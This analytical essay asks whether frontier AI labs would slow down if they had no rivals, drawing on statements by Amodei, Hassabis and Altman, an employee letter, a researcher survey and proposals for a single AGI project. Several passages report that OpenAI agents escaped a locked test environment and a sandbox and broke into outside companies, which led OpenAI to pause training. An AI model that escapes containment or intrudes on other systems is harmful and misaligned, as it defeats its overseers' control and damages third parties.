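A sole developer and a competitor would be funded equally soon if the prize were large enough. Investors who expect AGI to be worth $1 trillion should pay immediately in either case, and people who take Anthropic's talk of a $30 trillion market seriously might expect far more. Impatience has a similar effect, since investors who want a return of 20% a year instead of 5% would delay funding a monopoly only if the prize were less than 2.5 times the cost. A sole developer with excited or impatient backers might therefore get its money almost as quickly as a competitor would,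 while one with sceptical backers could wait for years.

The calculation assumes that everyone already knows AGI is possible and roughly what it would cost, but DeepMind's investors in 2010 knew neither. If only one organisation had ever tried to build AGI, its backers couldn't look to another company's success for reassurance. Most of the chips they were waiting for might not exist either, because chipmakers improved chips to supply many competing customers. A lab that lost its rivals today would still have those chips and the evidence from other companies' success.

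### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever tried to escape some of these pressures. In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a company with one goal, one product and a promise to "scale in peace", without chasing frequent product updates or trying to beat competitors' test scores. In 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, though it had no product on sale.

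SSI published no research for two years. In July 2026 it announced a "substantial" investment from the chipmaker Nvidia that would increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." By late August SSI had raised $7 billion in all, and *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that its first model might be close.

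The company had no customers to lose and no sales target to meet, yet it chose to speed up. Its stated reason is much like OpenAI's in 2019, when a small group with no products decided that its methods would work better on a larger scale. Neither explanation mentions a competitor. Both were also good ways to attract money, and admitting a fear of falling behind would have made a worse impression on investors.

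Sutskever kept his company away from commercial pressure, but rivals still affected it. Gross left for Meta in 2025. Investors had watched OpenAI and Anthropic become very valuable, and some may have invested in a company without a product at a $32 billion valuation because they feared missing the next success. Without those examples, Sutskever might have had the same plan with a budget closer to DeepMind's in 2010.

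That would matter less if the next advance depends more on ideas than on computing power. Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks AI is now returning to research because today's models generalise much less well than people do. A small group of curious scientists could make progress on that problem without much money. But Sutskever's company asked for a computer ten times larger as soon as it thought it had something worth building.

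## What lab leaders and staff say they would do if rivals stopped

Several heads of frontier labs said in 2026 that they would prefer to go more slowly if everyone else did too. No lab head seems to have said publicly what they would do with no competitors, so these remarks are the closest testimony on the question, but people often repeat them without the conditions attached.

### Hassabis and Amodei at Davos

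In January 2026 Hassabis and Amodei shared a stage at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything within one or two years, while Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten. According to the forum's transcript, Hassabis said it might be good to go slightly slower than even he predicted, so that society could get the change right, but "that would require some coordination". Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline and wished they had that long.

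The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told Amodei that he could just slow down. He replied that he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

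At the end, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AGI took a little longer. "I would prefer that," Hassabis answered. "I think that would be better for the world." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* attributes those words to Amodei. The machine-made transcript, which may contain errors, attributes them to Hassabis, and they follow directly from his previous answer. Transformer also reports that when asked on another panel whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Hassabis said, "I think so."

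Amodei's wish implies a large sacrifice by his own standards. If AGI arrived in five years instead of two, its cures would come three years later, and at the present rate about 186 million people would die in those three years. Someone who counts only the survival of people alive today should accept the delay only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 2.3 percentage points. So if Amodei meant what he said, he thinks the danger of hurrying outweighs the lives lost to delay, and competition keeps him from acting on that view.

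Hassabis's answer is weaker evidence because a pause joined by every company and country is so unlikely that he could endorse one with little risk of having to follow through.

### Slowing down together and slowing down alone

A lab that slows down together with its rivals gets some advantages that a sole developer would not. It keeps its position relative to them and saves some of the money it was spending to keep up. If the agreement includes rules that are expensive to follow, those rules may also discourage newcomers.

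Let *s* stand for these advantages, with *b* again the gain from having AGI sooner and *c* the expected harm from hurrying. A lab should prefer a joint slowdown to a race if *c* + *s* > *b*, but a sole developer hurries whenever *b* > *c*. Suppose *b* is 10, *c* is 7 and *s* is 5. The lab would agree to a joint slowdown, because 12 is more than 10, but would still hurry if its rivals disappeared. So unless *s* is small, a lab's offer to slow down if everyone else does doesn't show that *b* is smaller than *c*.

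A lab that would go slowly on its own might still reject an agreement because it expected the others to cheat. Amodei has doubts about enforcing a deal with foreign governments, so his reluctance to sign one wouldn't show that he wants to go fast.

Most proposals lab leaders made in 2026 were for joint limits. In July Hassabis called for an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, Semafor reports, the frontier labs could coordinate a slowdown. He warned that racing was making AI more dangerous, which supports the view that competition sets the pace. But the 30-day review would mainly delay release, and he didn't say how fast Google DeepMind would go if it had no rivals.

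Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei published similar diagnoses and remedies within five weeks. All three wanted government to regulate frontier AI. Leaders could support regulation because they want to slow down, or only because they don't want their company to be the only one restrained.

The limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November would also apply to all labs. They argued that without shared rules, cautious labs would be left behind, and suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. For now, OpenAI can support the idea without changing anything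 it does.

In the proposal, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, this is a promise that OpenAI would stop whatever its rivals do. But the company could keep that promise while moving as fast as possible towards the point where control was in doubt, and it would judge for itself when it had reached that point.

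### The reasons they give for the present speed

Lab leaders' stated reasons for hurrying now may be more useful than their statements about a hypothetical agreement. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls that around 2017 the company became convinced that progress came mainly from computing power. It then sought far more computing power than it had planned to use, because it believed this was "the only way for us to be at the frontier" and to influence the effects of AGI. He gives the same reason for OpenAI's current work on AI that can do AI research.

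Wanting to stay at the frontier is a reason to hurry only if there are rivals, since a sole developer is at the frontier however slowly it works. OpenAI's jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 seemed to come mostly from a belief that larger models would work. By Pachocki's account, that belief gave OpenAI a way to make progress, but the company moved quickly partly because it wanted to stay in front. He wrote this nine years later, in an essay that argues for international coordination, so he may overstate competition's role at the time.

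Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. Most of that need would disappear if OpenAI had no competitors, although its own agents could still escape and its customers could still misuse them. He hopes that AI will produce new therapies and material abundance, but he says most of the focus should be on getting safely through the next few years. The number of people dying each day is therefore presumably not his main motive.

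Pachocki also describes a night in mid-2023, after experiments gave his team confidence that it could train models to reason on a much larger scale. He and a colleague stayed at the office, thinking less about test scores and products than about how they would see machines smarter than themselves and how to alert people to it. They then continued the research. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos also kept working, but they wanted to see the result before discussing the danger, while Pachocki says he was already worried. His account is consistent with feeling unable to stop, though it doesn't show whether rivals or the research itself made him feel that way.

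Amodei writes in his September essay that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then couldn't deceive people or act on their own to any great extent, so studying them for signs of later dangers would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he thought that the models were an excellent source of evidence and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

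That argument doesn't depend on rivals. If Amodei is right about his own views, then even as the only developer he would have seen no safety reason to go slowly in 2023, but a strong one three years later. This is close to the plan that often comes out best in Bostrom's model, which is to develop fast and then pause. Amodei's views also suggest that competition can't account for all of Anthropic's haste, because for much of the company's history its chief executive saw little to gain from going slower.

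Amodei does give a reason for wanting to lead that depends on competitors. Anthropic hopes that other companies will copy its safety practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". In his November essay, he says this works better if Anthropic leads, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic would not need to be ahead if there were no other companies to influence.

### What employees signed

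*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of 28 July, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. It doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that "they don't want a pause". An employee who wanted to continue at full speed now but be able to slow down later could consistently sign the statement.

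The statement is good evidence that many employees think competition stops a company from slowing down on its own, but it isn't good evidence that they would slow down if the competition ended. Signatories were also a small share of the staff. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the evening of the first day, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
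|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares understate the support. Many employees had barely had time to read the statement, and by early August Willison counted 1,324 signatories. Company headcounts also include people in sales and other jobs far from research. Some employees who agreed may not have wanted to say so in public, and almost a quarter of first-day signatories were anonymous.

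In other ways, the list may exaggerate how worried the staff are. Half of the signatories in the table work for Anthropic, which has attracted many people because of its interest in safety. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior staff, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Amodei. These people have much more influence over the pace than a typical employee, but the list can't show what a typical employee wants.

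Seventy signatories on the first day left comments, which are more informative than the carefully worded statement. Many commenters blame competition. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the labs seemed "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does."

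Others pointed to causes of fast development that would remain without rivals. Toby Scales, who works for Google Cloud, didn't want the demands of capital markets alone to shape AI. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, said that AI models do more of his team's work each month and have significantly sped up its progress. A sole developer would have the same models, so its progress would speed up too unless it chose to hold back.

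Geoff Penington of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, said that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". Although he could resign, his wish suggests that he doesn't feel free to put less effort into finding them, and that he would be relieved if the pressure disappeared.

### A resignation and a survey

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the statement in July and announced on 8 September that he was leaving the company. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he didn't want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives".

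Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the industry, so there is little reason to doubt that he meant what he said. He agreed that the companies were racing but thought each was still responsible for its own part in the race. His resignation can't show, however, what his employers would do if they weren't competing with each other.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best. Someone with that estimate who cares only about people now alive should welcome a year's delay even if it removed only a twelfth of the danger. So at least some of the people building these models would have much stronger reasons to slow down than to hurry if they had no competitors.

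A larger survey gives a different impression. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make the researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, if any change in speed affected all projects equally.

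About 35% of respondents preferred slower progress, 27% preferred the current speed and 38% preferred faster progress. Only 5% chose "much slower", compared with 16% who chose "much faster". The question assumed that every project would speed up or slow down together, so nobody would gain on a rival. Those who wanted faster progress must have had some other reason, such as its benefits or their own interest in the results.

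Most of these researchers did not work at frontier labs, and they answered before AI agents had broken into anyone's computers. Many would probably answer differently now. They were also saying what would be good for humanity, not necessarily what they would do if they were close to a discovery. Still, the survey is better evidence than the leaders' remarks in one respect, because the researchers had no company to defend and no legislation to influence. In 2023, at least, a large part of the field was not eager to slow down, even if everyone else did.

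### The race as a justification

Some critics think founders talk about competition because it lets them do what they already wanted. Arguments for continuing have named different rivals over the years. In 2015 Altman told Musk that someone other than Google should build AGI first. In January 2026 Amodei cited foreign adversaries, and in September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

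The journalist Karen Hao makes a broader version of this argument. Her history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires, and she has said that an empire presents itself as the good one that must grow strong enough to beat an evil one. On this view, the companies would soon find another rival to fear if Google and China both disappeared.

However, a change of rival doesn't prove that the rivalry is an excuse, because a company can face real pressure from one competitor after another. Google was far ahead in 2015, and Chinese labs are close behind now. Hao's comparison is better evidence of how companies talk than of how they would behave without competitors.

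In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that there was little evidence that China was making an all-out effort to reach AGI first, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. If he was right, American companies were describing a race that China had not yet entered.

But a lab that isn't racing can still overtake one that stops. Amodei wrote in November that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese companies kept up their present speed, they would take the lead during any pause longer than that, whatever their government intended.

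Rivals might slow down if the leading lab did, because followers learn from the leader. When OpenAI showed that large language models worked, others knew what to copy. An American slowdown could therefore slow Chinese labs too, at least for a while. A lab that says competition forces it to hurry may be responsible for some of its competitors' speed. Lab leaders don't often mention this, though Amodei's remark about accelerating the field comes close.

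The blogger thezvi, who strongly supports the employees' statement, thinks the labs are "massively underinvesting" in safety and that moving resources to it would be in their own interest, partly because customers would buy more. If he is right, competition doesn't directly explain why they haven't done it. It could still be an indirect cause, since a rushed manager might neglect an investment that takes a year to pay off. But absorption in the work or misjudgement would also explain it, even if the labs had no rivals.

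The critics could be right even if the race is real. A founder might be unable to slow down safely and also have no wish to. That founder would be telling the truth about the pressure, but the suggestion that everything would change without it would be false.

### Pausing while rivals carry on

What a lab does alone can be better evidence of its motives than what it promises to do with others. A lab that pauses while its rivals carry on must think that *c* > *b* + *r*, where *r* is again the further loss from coming second. This implies *c* > *b*, so a sole developer with the same motives would also have paused. A lab's decision to keep going is weaker evidence, since the reason could be either its rivals or its own wishes.

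OpenAI paused twice in 2026. In July it disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reports that Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its model training. According to a later Axios report, the pause covered only parts of the company's frontier-model development. OpenAI said in its disclosure, which Nolan quotes, that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved.

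OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and presented it as a great advance. According to Constantin, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models later that month, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment used for training. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

These pauses show that a lab can stop for a time without its rivals' agreement, contrary to what many of the signatories believe. They are less helpful for predicting how OpenAI would normally behave as a sole developer. Both followed accidents, when the expected harm from carrying on was unusually obvious. A company whose software has just broken into another company also has legal and regulatory reasons to stop. OpenAI may have stopped only until *c* fell back to its usual level, and that level could be lower than *b*.

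Anthropic's delay is better evidence because no accident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted time to improve its model's alignment and the security around it. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 people to safety work.

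A person who believed in AGI's benefits could easily justify this delay. If it made AGI arrive six weeks later, about seven million people would die in the meantime at the present rate. By the same rule as before, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.09 percentage points. The delay was also good publicity for a company that was asking Congress for new laws, and it would have cost less if the computers had other useful work to do. A year's delay would have been harder to explain in those ways.

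A lab that hurries only because of its rivals should welcome rules that slow everybody down. OpenAI's record on this is mixed. In September it asked for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". But Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, accuses it of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that Brockman has been the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for industry-friendly policies.

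OpenAI could reasonably prefer one national law to many state laws, and an audit doesn't itself limit how fast a lab can move. But a company that wanted a joint slowdown would have a strong interest in audits, because labs can't trust each other to slow down unless someone can check. Anthropic has gone further, promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its own staff, whether or not other labs do the same. A lab that planned to cheat on a slowdown would be unwise to give outsiders that access.

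The labs could also try to reach an agreement without waiting for a law. In a letter on 4 September (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged them to do so immediately. Eight days later the heads of four labs endorsed a slower pace, but at the end of November OpenAI was still proposing that labs agree on limits. Competition law may partly explain the delay. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A lab eager to slow down could avoid this difficulty without a secret deal by publishing its own limit and promising to tighten it when others did.

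Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Landymore reports that Amodei acknowledged he had previously called for 60 days. If competition is the only reason for the shorter wait, Anthropic would wait the full 60 days once its rivals did. Nobody outside the company can check that yet, but a rival could test it by adopting a 60-day wait first.

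## What follows when all competition is removed

Each of the three ways of removing competition would leave different motives and resources behind.

| | Foreign rivals only | All rivals from today | All rivals from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission and curiosity | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Ambition | Remains | Remains, except the wish to beat other labs | Remains, except the wish to beat other labs |
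| Fear of a worse developer | Remains among American labs | Gone | Never arises |
| Labs that began as an answer to another lab | Remain | One could be the survivor | Never exist |
| Chips and trained staff | Remain | Remain, including those of the closed labs | Mostly never exist |
| Investors | Can choose among several labs | Have one lab to back | Have no successful lab to learn from |

If only foreign rivals disappeared, the American labs would mainly lose an argument against regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI has opposed some copyright rules, arguing that they would hurt America's prospects against China. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Without foreign competitors, neither position would make much sense, and one government could regulate every remaining lab without a treaty. Development might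 therefore slow even if the labs competed as fiercely as ever, but only if Congress chose to regulate them.

If every rival closed today, the survivor might be a company, such as Anthropic, that no longer had its original reason to exist. It would still have thousands of employees, expensive computers and investors who wanted a return. Better models would probably still earn more money. Amodei told the World Economic Forum that Anthropic's revenue had risen with its models' abilities, from $100 million in 2023 to $10 billion in 2025. Some of its customers presumably chose it over a competitor, which would be impossible in a monopoly, but others had never paid for AI before.

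The surviving lab could even speed up, because it could hire the closed labs' researchers and rent their data centres. If five labs had the same number of chips and one took over the rest, it could leave three-fifths of the total idle and still use twice as many as before. But it might struggle to keep its staff working as intensely. At Davos, Hassabis credited Google's return to the top partly to regaining "the intensity and focus" of a start-up, and a lab with nobody to catch up with would have less need of either.

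Removing all rivals from the start would reduce resources much more. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would not exist, since each was founded in response to another company. The most likely sole developer would be something like DeepMind in 2010, whose founders had the same motives but £2 million to spend. It would probably progress much more slowly than any lab today.

### When each cause is enough

A burglar sets off two alarm sensors at once, and either would have made the bell ring. Disconnecting either one alone would change nothing, but that doesn't mean neither sensor works. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that an effect has several causes and each would have been enough on its own.

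A lab can also have two motives for hurrying, each of which would be enough alone. In the earlier inequality, a developer with rivals hurries if *b* + *r* > *c*. Suppose the gain from having AGI sooner (*b*) is 10, the further loss from coming second (*r*) is 8 and the expected harm from hurrying (*c*) is 7. This developer would hurry for the benefits alone or for fear of a rival alone, because *b* and *r* are each greater than *c*.

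Even if a critic shows that a lab would hurry without competitors, competition might be enough by itself to make the lab hurry, so it isn't necessarily an excuse. A chief executive who shows that competition is enough still hasn't shown that the company would slow down without it. Overdetermination also makes it risky to judge the effect of competition by removing rivals one at a time, since the last one might matter when none of the others seemed to.

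### Two invented cases

Two invented cases with numbers make the difference easier to see. In both, three drivers affect the pace of development: the developers' own motives, rivalry at home and rivalry abroad.

In the first case, the pace depends only on the strongest driver. Motive has a strength of 8, and domestic and foreign rivalry each have a strength of 9. In the second case, the drivers' effects multiply, with motive contributing a factor of 2, domestic rivalry 2.5 and foreign rivalry 2.

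| | Strongest driver sets the pace | Drivers multiply |
|---|---|---|
| All three drivers | 9 | 2 × 2.5 × 2 = 10 |
| Without foreign rivalry | 9 | 2 × 2.5 = 5 |
| Without any rivalry | 8 | 2 |

If AGI were five years away at the present pace, a sole developer would take a little over five and a half years in the first case and 25 years in the second. If only the foreign rivals were removed, it would still take five years in the first case but ten in the second.

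Multiplication also means that how much of the pace is due to China depends on which rivalry is removed first. If foreign rivalry is removed first, the pace falls by 5, from 10 to 5. If domestic rivalry is removed first, the pace falls to 4, and removing foreign rivalry then lowers it by only another 2.

The sole developer's speed depends on how strong its motives are and how the drivers combine. If motive had a strength of 3 in the first case instead of 8, the pace would stay at 9 when the foreign rivals disappeared, then fall to 3 when the remaining rivals did. Anyone who had seen only the first step might have expected no change from the second.

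### How to tell the cases apart

If the strongest driver sets the pace, a lab that already has strong rivals should not speed up when another arrives that is no more threatening than they are. If the drivers multiply, the lab should speed up somewhat with each newcomer. Researchers could test this by comparing how fast the older labs were increasing their computing power before and after xAI arrived in 2023, or before and after China's DeepSeek drew wide attention in early 2025. Google's rush after ChatGPT can't distinguish the two cases, because ChatGPT was the first chatbot to threaten Google seriously, and Google would be expected to speed up in either case.

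Researchers could compare labs that have the same rivals but different motives. If competition alone sets the pace, a lab full of enthusiasts would go no faster than one run by managers who cared only about keeping up, but it would go faster if motives also matter. Finding two such labs with similar budgets would be difficult.

A pause at one lab might also be informative. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), while smaller runs continued. If drivers multiply one another's effects, OpenAI's competitors should have felt slightly less pressure and eased off. But they may have seen a chance to get ahead, and a few weeks is too short for outsiders to detect a change of pace.

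A shortage of chips could make all these tests uninformative. At Davos, Amodei named chips, chip manufacturing and training time as parts of AI development that AI can't necessarily speed up. If every lab is already using all the chips it can get, a weaker rival or a weaker motive might have no visible effect. Closing one lab could speed up the others by freeing its chips for them.

None of these comparisons would measure how fast a lab would move if motive alone drove it. Measuring that requires labs with hardly any rivals, and the nearest examples, such as DeepMind in 2010, also had hardly any money.

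### Whether Amodei and Hassabis could work it out

Amodei said at Davos that he and Hassabis could work things out if America didn't sell chips to China, which is a prediction about the first removal. He was speaking off the cuff and may have meant Western labs in general, but taken literally, his claim depends on several assumptions.

Export controls would remove Chinese competition only if Chinese labs couldn't compete without the withheld chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives some support to the idea that they couldn't, since it judges that chip smuggling is relatively small and that a fully Chinese supply chain is years if not decades away. But labs that are already close behind could keep going with the chips they have, so export controls would probably lengthen the American lead without making it permanent.

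The claim also leaves out OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and any company that might join them. Ten months later, Amodei wrote of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Each additional lab makes an agreement harder to keep. If each lab independently had a 90% chance of keeping its word, there would be an 81% chance that two labs both did, but only a 59% chance that five all did. Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind day to day in January, also no longer does.

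Finally, Amodei and Hassabis would have to want to slow down once foreign rivals were gone. The evidence that they would is fairly good, since both have said they would prefer more time. But they also have strong reasons of their own to want AGI. At Davos, Amodei praised Google and Anthropic as companies led by researchers whose "North Star" is hard scientific problems. In his September essay, he wrote that he feels the urgency of AI's benefits personally, having survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He and Hassabis might agree that the present pace is too fast and still disagree about how much to slow down.

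### Companies that might start later

Even if the existing labs agreed to stop competing, someone else could start a rival project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a rule of thumb for when a rival would be profitable. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, a second project that gets half the revenue can pay for itself.

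Suppose AGI costs 100 to train and brings in 300. This rule leaves room for a second project and almost for a third. But the rule assumes that competition doesn't lower prices. If a price war between two projects cut total revenue to 150, each would receive 75 and lose 25. A newcomer that expected this would stay out, unless it wanted AGI for reasons other than profit.

The cost already excludes most organisations, leaving a few extremely rich potential entrants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that, on past trends, training one frontier model will cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade, and the computers to train it will cost about ten times as much. It concludes that this rules out nearly everyone except Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, the AI companies that work with them and their Chinese equivalents.

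Closing the present labs would make entry easier, because a newcomer could hire their researchers and use their data centres. So in practice, a sole developer would need a law to keep others out. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a treaty that would make one international institution the only legal developer of advanced AI. Cloud companies would have to block everyone else's training runs above a set limit. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have used.

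That limit would have to fall over time, since better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing power. Controls on chips could help, because so few companies make and buy the most advanced chips that a useful chip register could start with reports from six firms. A sole developer that trusted these controls could slow down without worrying about rivals. If it thought the controls were failing, the possibility of new rivals would give it a reason to hurry again.

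### What single projects are supposed to do to the pace

Many proposals for a single project would merge the labs at home but leave foreign rivals in place. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), for instance, accepts an "imperative for speed" because of China's investment in AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of countries it calls "bridge powers", and this partnership would add a competitor.

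The 2024 note from Forethought leaves open whether merging the Western labs would speed up or slow down development. Pooling their computing power would speed it up, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down. China might respond by merging its own labs or by trying to obstruct the American project, perhaps with a blockade of Taiwan. The note predicts less racing between Western developers, but perhaps not much less, because teams inside the project could still race one another and regulation could have restrained separate companies without a merger.

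Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite network. Member countries would ban frontier training outside the project and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The note accepts that AGI would come sooner, in exchange for a bigger lead and the ability to "stop and start" at the most dangerous stage. This resembles Bostrom's plan of developing fast and then pausing.

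MAGIC would be much slower, because its task would be to build AI as safely as possible rather than as soon as possible. It would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, redesign them until it could prove them safe, and only then extend their abilities. If it couldn't prove them safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence. In the meantime it could use narrower AI systems to look for cures, so the delay would do less harm.

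### Whether a project would restrain itself

These expectations depend on what the project's staff want. The 2024 note covers rivalry between teams, competition with China and the abuse of power, but it doesn't treat the staff's eagerness as a cause of speed. MAGIC relies on its mandate, but it also plans to attract the world's best researchers with computers that nobody else may use, and some of them would surely come because they wanted to build AGI.

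A mandate might still work, because proving that an AI system is safe is a hard scientific problem that curious researchers might enjoy as much as making the system more capable. But the scientists at Los Alamos worked harder after Germany surrendered, which is a reason for doubt.

In arguing for a project led by America and its allies, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* comes closer to recognising motives that don't need a rival. It says that private companies hurry because of market competition, shareholders and limited cash, and only the first of these requires a competitor. It expects the allied project's clear lead to leave more time for safety, but its proposal would also let the participating companies profit from frontier AI, so they would still face pressure from shareholders.

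The Intelsat plan has a similar weakness. Its members would own shares, and the project would sell more in stages to pay for successive training runs. It would therefore have to keep persuading buyers that AGI was worth the money, which is easier after a series of impressive results.

The plan does include ways to slow or stop development. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone, but major decisions such as deployment would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The switches are meant for use if the United States tries to seize the project. Another country could presumably also use them to stop a reckless training run, though it might hesitate because it would own part of the result.

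### Agreements and outside limits

If rivalry sets the pace, developers need an agreement to slow down that each can trust the others to keep. Leo Gao of OpenAI called for this in a comment quoted by Axios, writing that "we must coordinate to slow down". Once the agreement was in place, developers would have little reason to break it, since each had been hurrying only because the others were.

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power among more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox explain in a summary that it would start with a deal between the United States and China, under which each would regulate its own companies. Trust would depend on inspection, so everyone could check what the others were doing. About 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres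 that countries could declare, and checks might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one.

If mission, curiosity and ambition set the pace, removing competitors isn't enough to slow development. In the first invented case, ending rivalry would lower the pace only from 9 to 8. A sole developer would also need limits that it couldn't change on its own, such as a cap on computing power or a licence requirement for each more capable model. Ideally, the people enforcing these limits would neither own stock in the project nor be as enthusiastic about it as its staff.

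However, a sole developer would be unusually hard to control from outside. According to Forethought's 2024 note, fewer independent people would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. Competing companies also have to offer useful products to survive, whereas a monopoly does so only while some policy requires it, and policies are easier to reverse than competitive pressure. Removing competition could therefore make outside limits both more necessary and less reliable. Partly for this reason, the note's low-confidence best guess is that merging the Western labs would do more harm than good.

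Governments could partly avoid choosing between these views by making an agreement with inspections to check compliance. A cap on training would bind both a company that fears its rivals and one that simply wants AGI. But a lab with strong motives of its own could sign a pledge with other labs and then look for loopholes. A government that doesn't know which kind of lab it is dealing with should therefore prefer limits it can enforce, even if they take longer to negotiate.

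Narrow limits could also weaken the case for haste. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests giving an international project a monopoly only on large training runs meant to automate AI research or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could then keep building medical AI. A founder who mainly wanted to cure diseases would lose less by waiting for AGI, though one who wanted to build AGI personally would object as strongly as before.

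### Pausing without losing one's place

A defender of the single project can reply that even a very eager sole developer would be safer than a racing one, because it could pause without losing its place. In the earlier example, *b* is 10, *r* is 8 and *c* is 7, so the developer hurries with or without a rival. If a worrying test result raised *c* to 12, a developer with a rival would still hurry, because *b* + *r* is 18, but a sole developer would stop, because *b* alone is less than 12.

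So a sole developer could look no more cautious than its former competitors for years and then behave differently when the danger became clear. It could have this advantage while caring just as much about AGI, but only if it recognised the danger. If enthusiasm led it to estimate *c* at 9 when the true figure was 12, it would carry on. The danger was easy for OpenAI to recognise in July, when its agents had broken into other companies' systems. An ambiguous warning halfway through a training run that people had worked towards for years would be a harder test.

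The ability to pause also depends on all rivals being gone. If a country merged its labs to beat China, its leaders might find a pause harder to defend than separate companies would, even if they had a longer lead.

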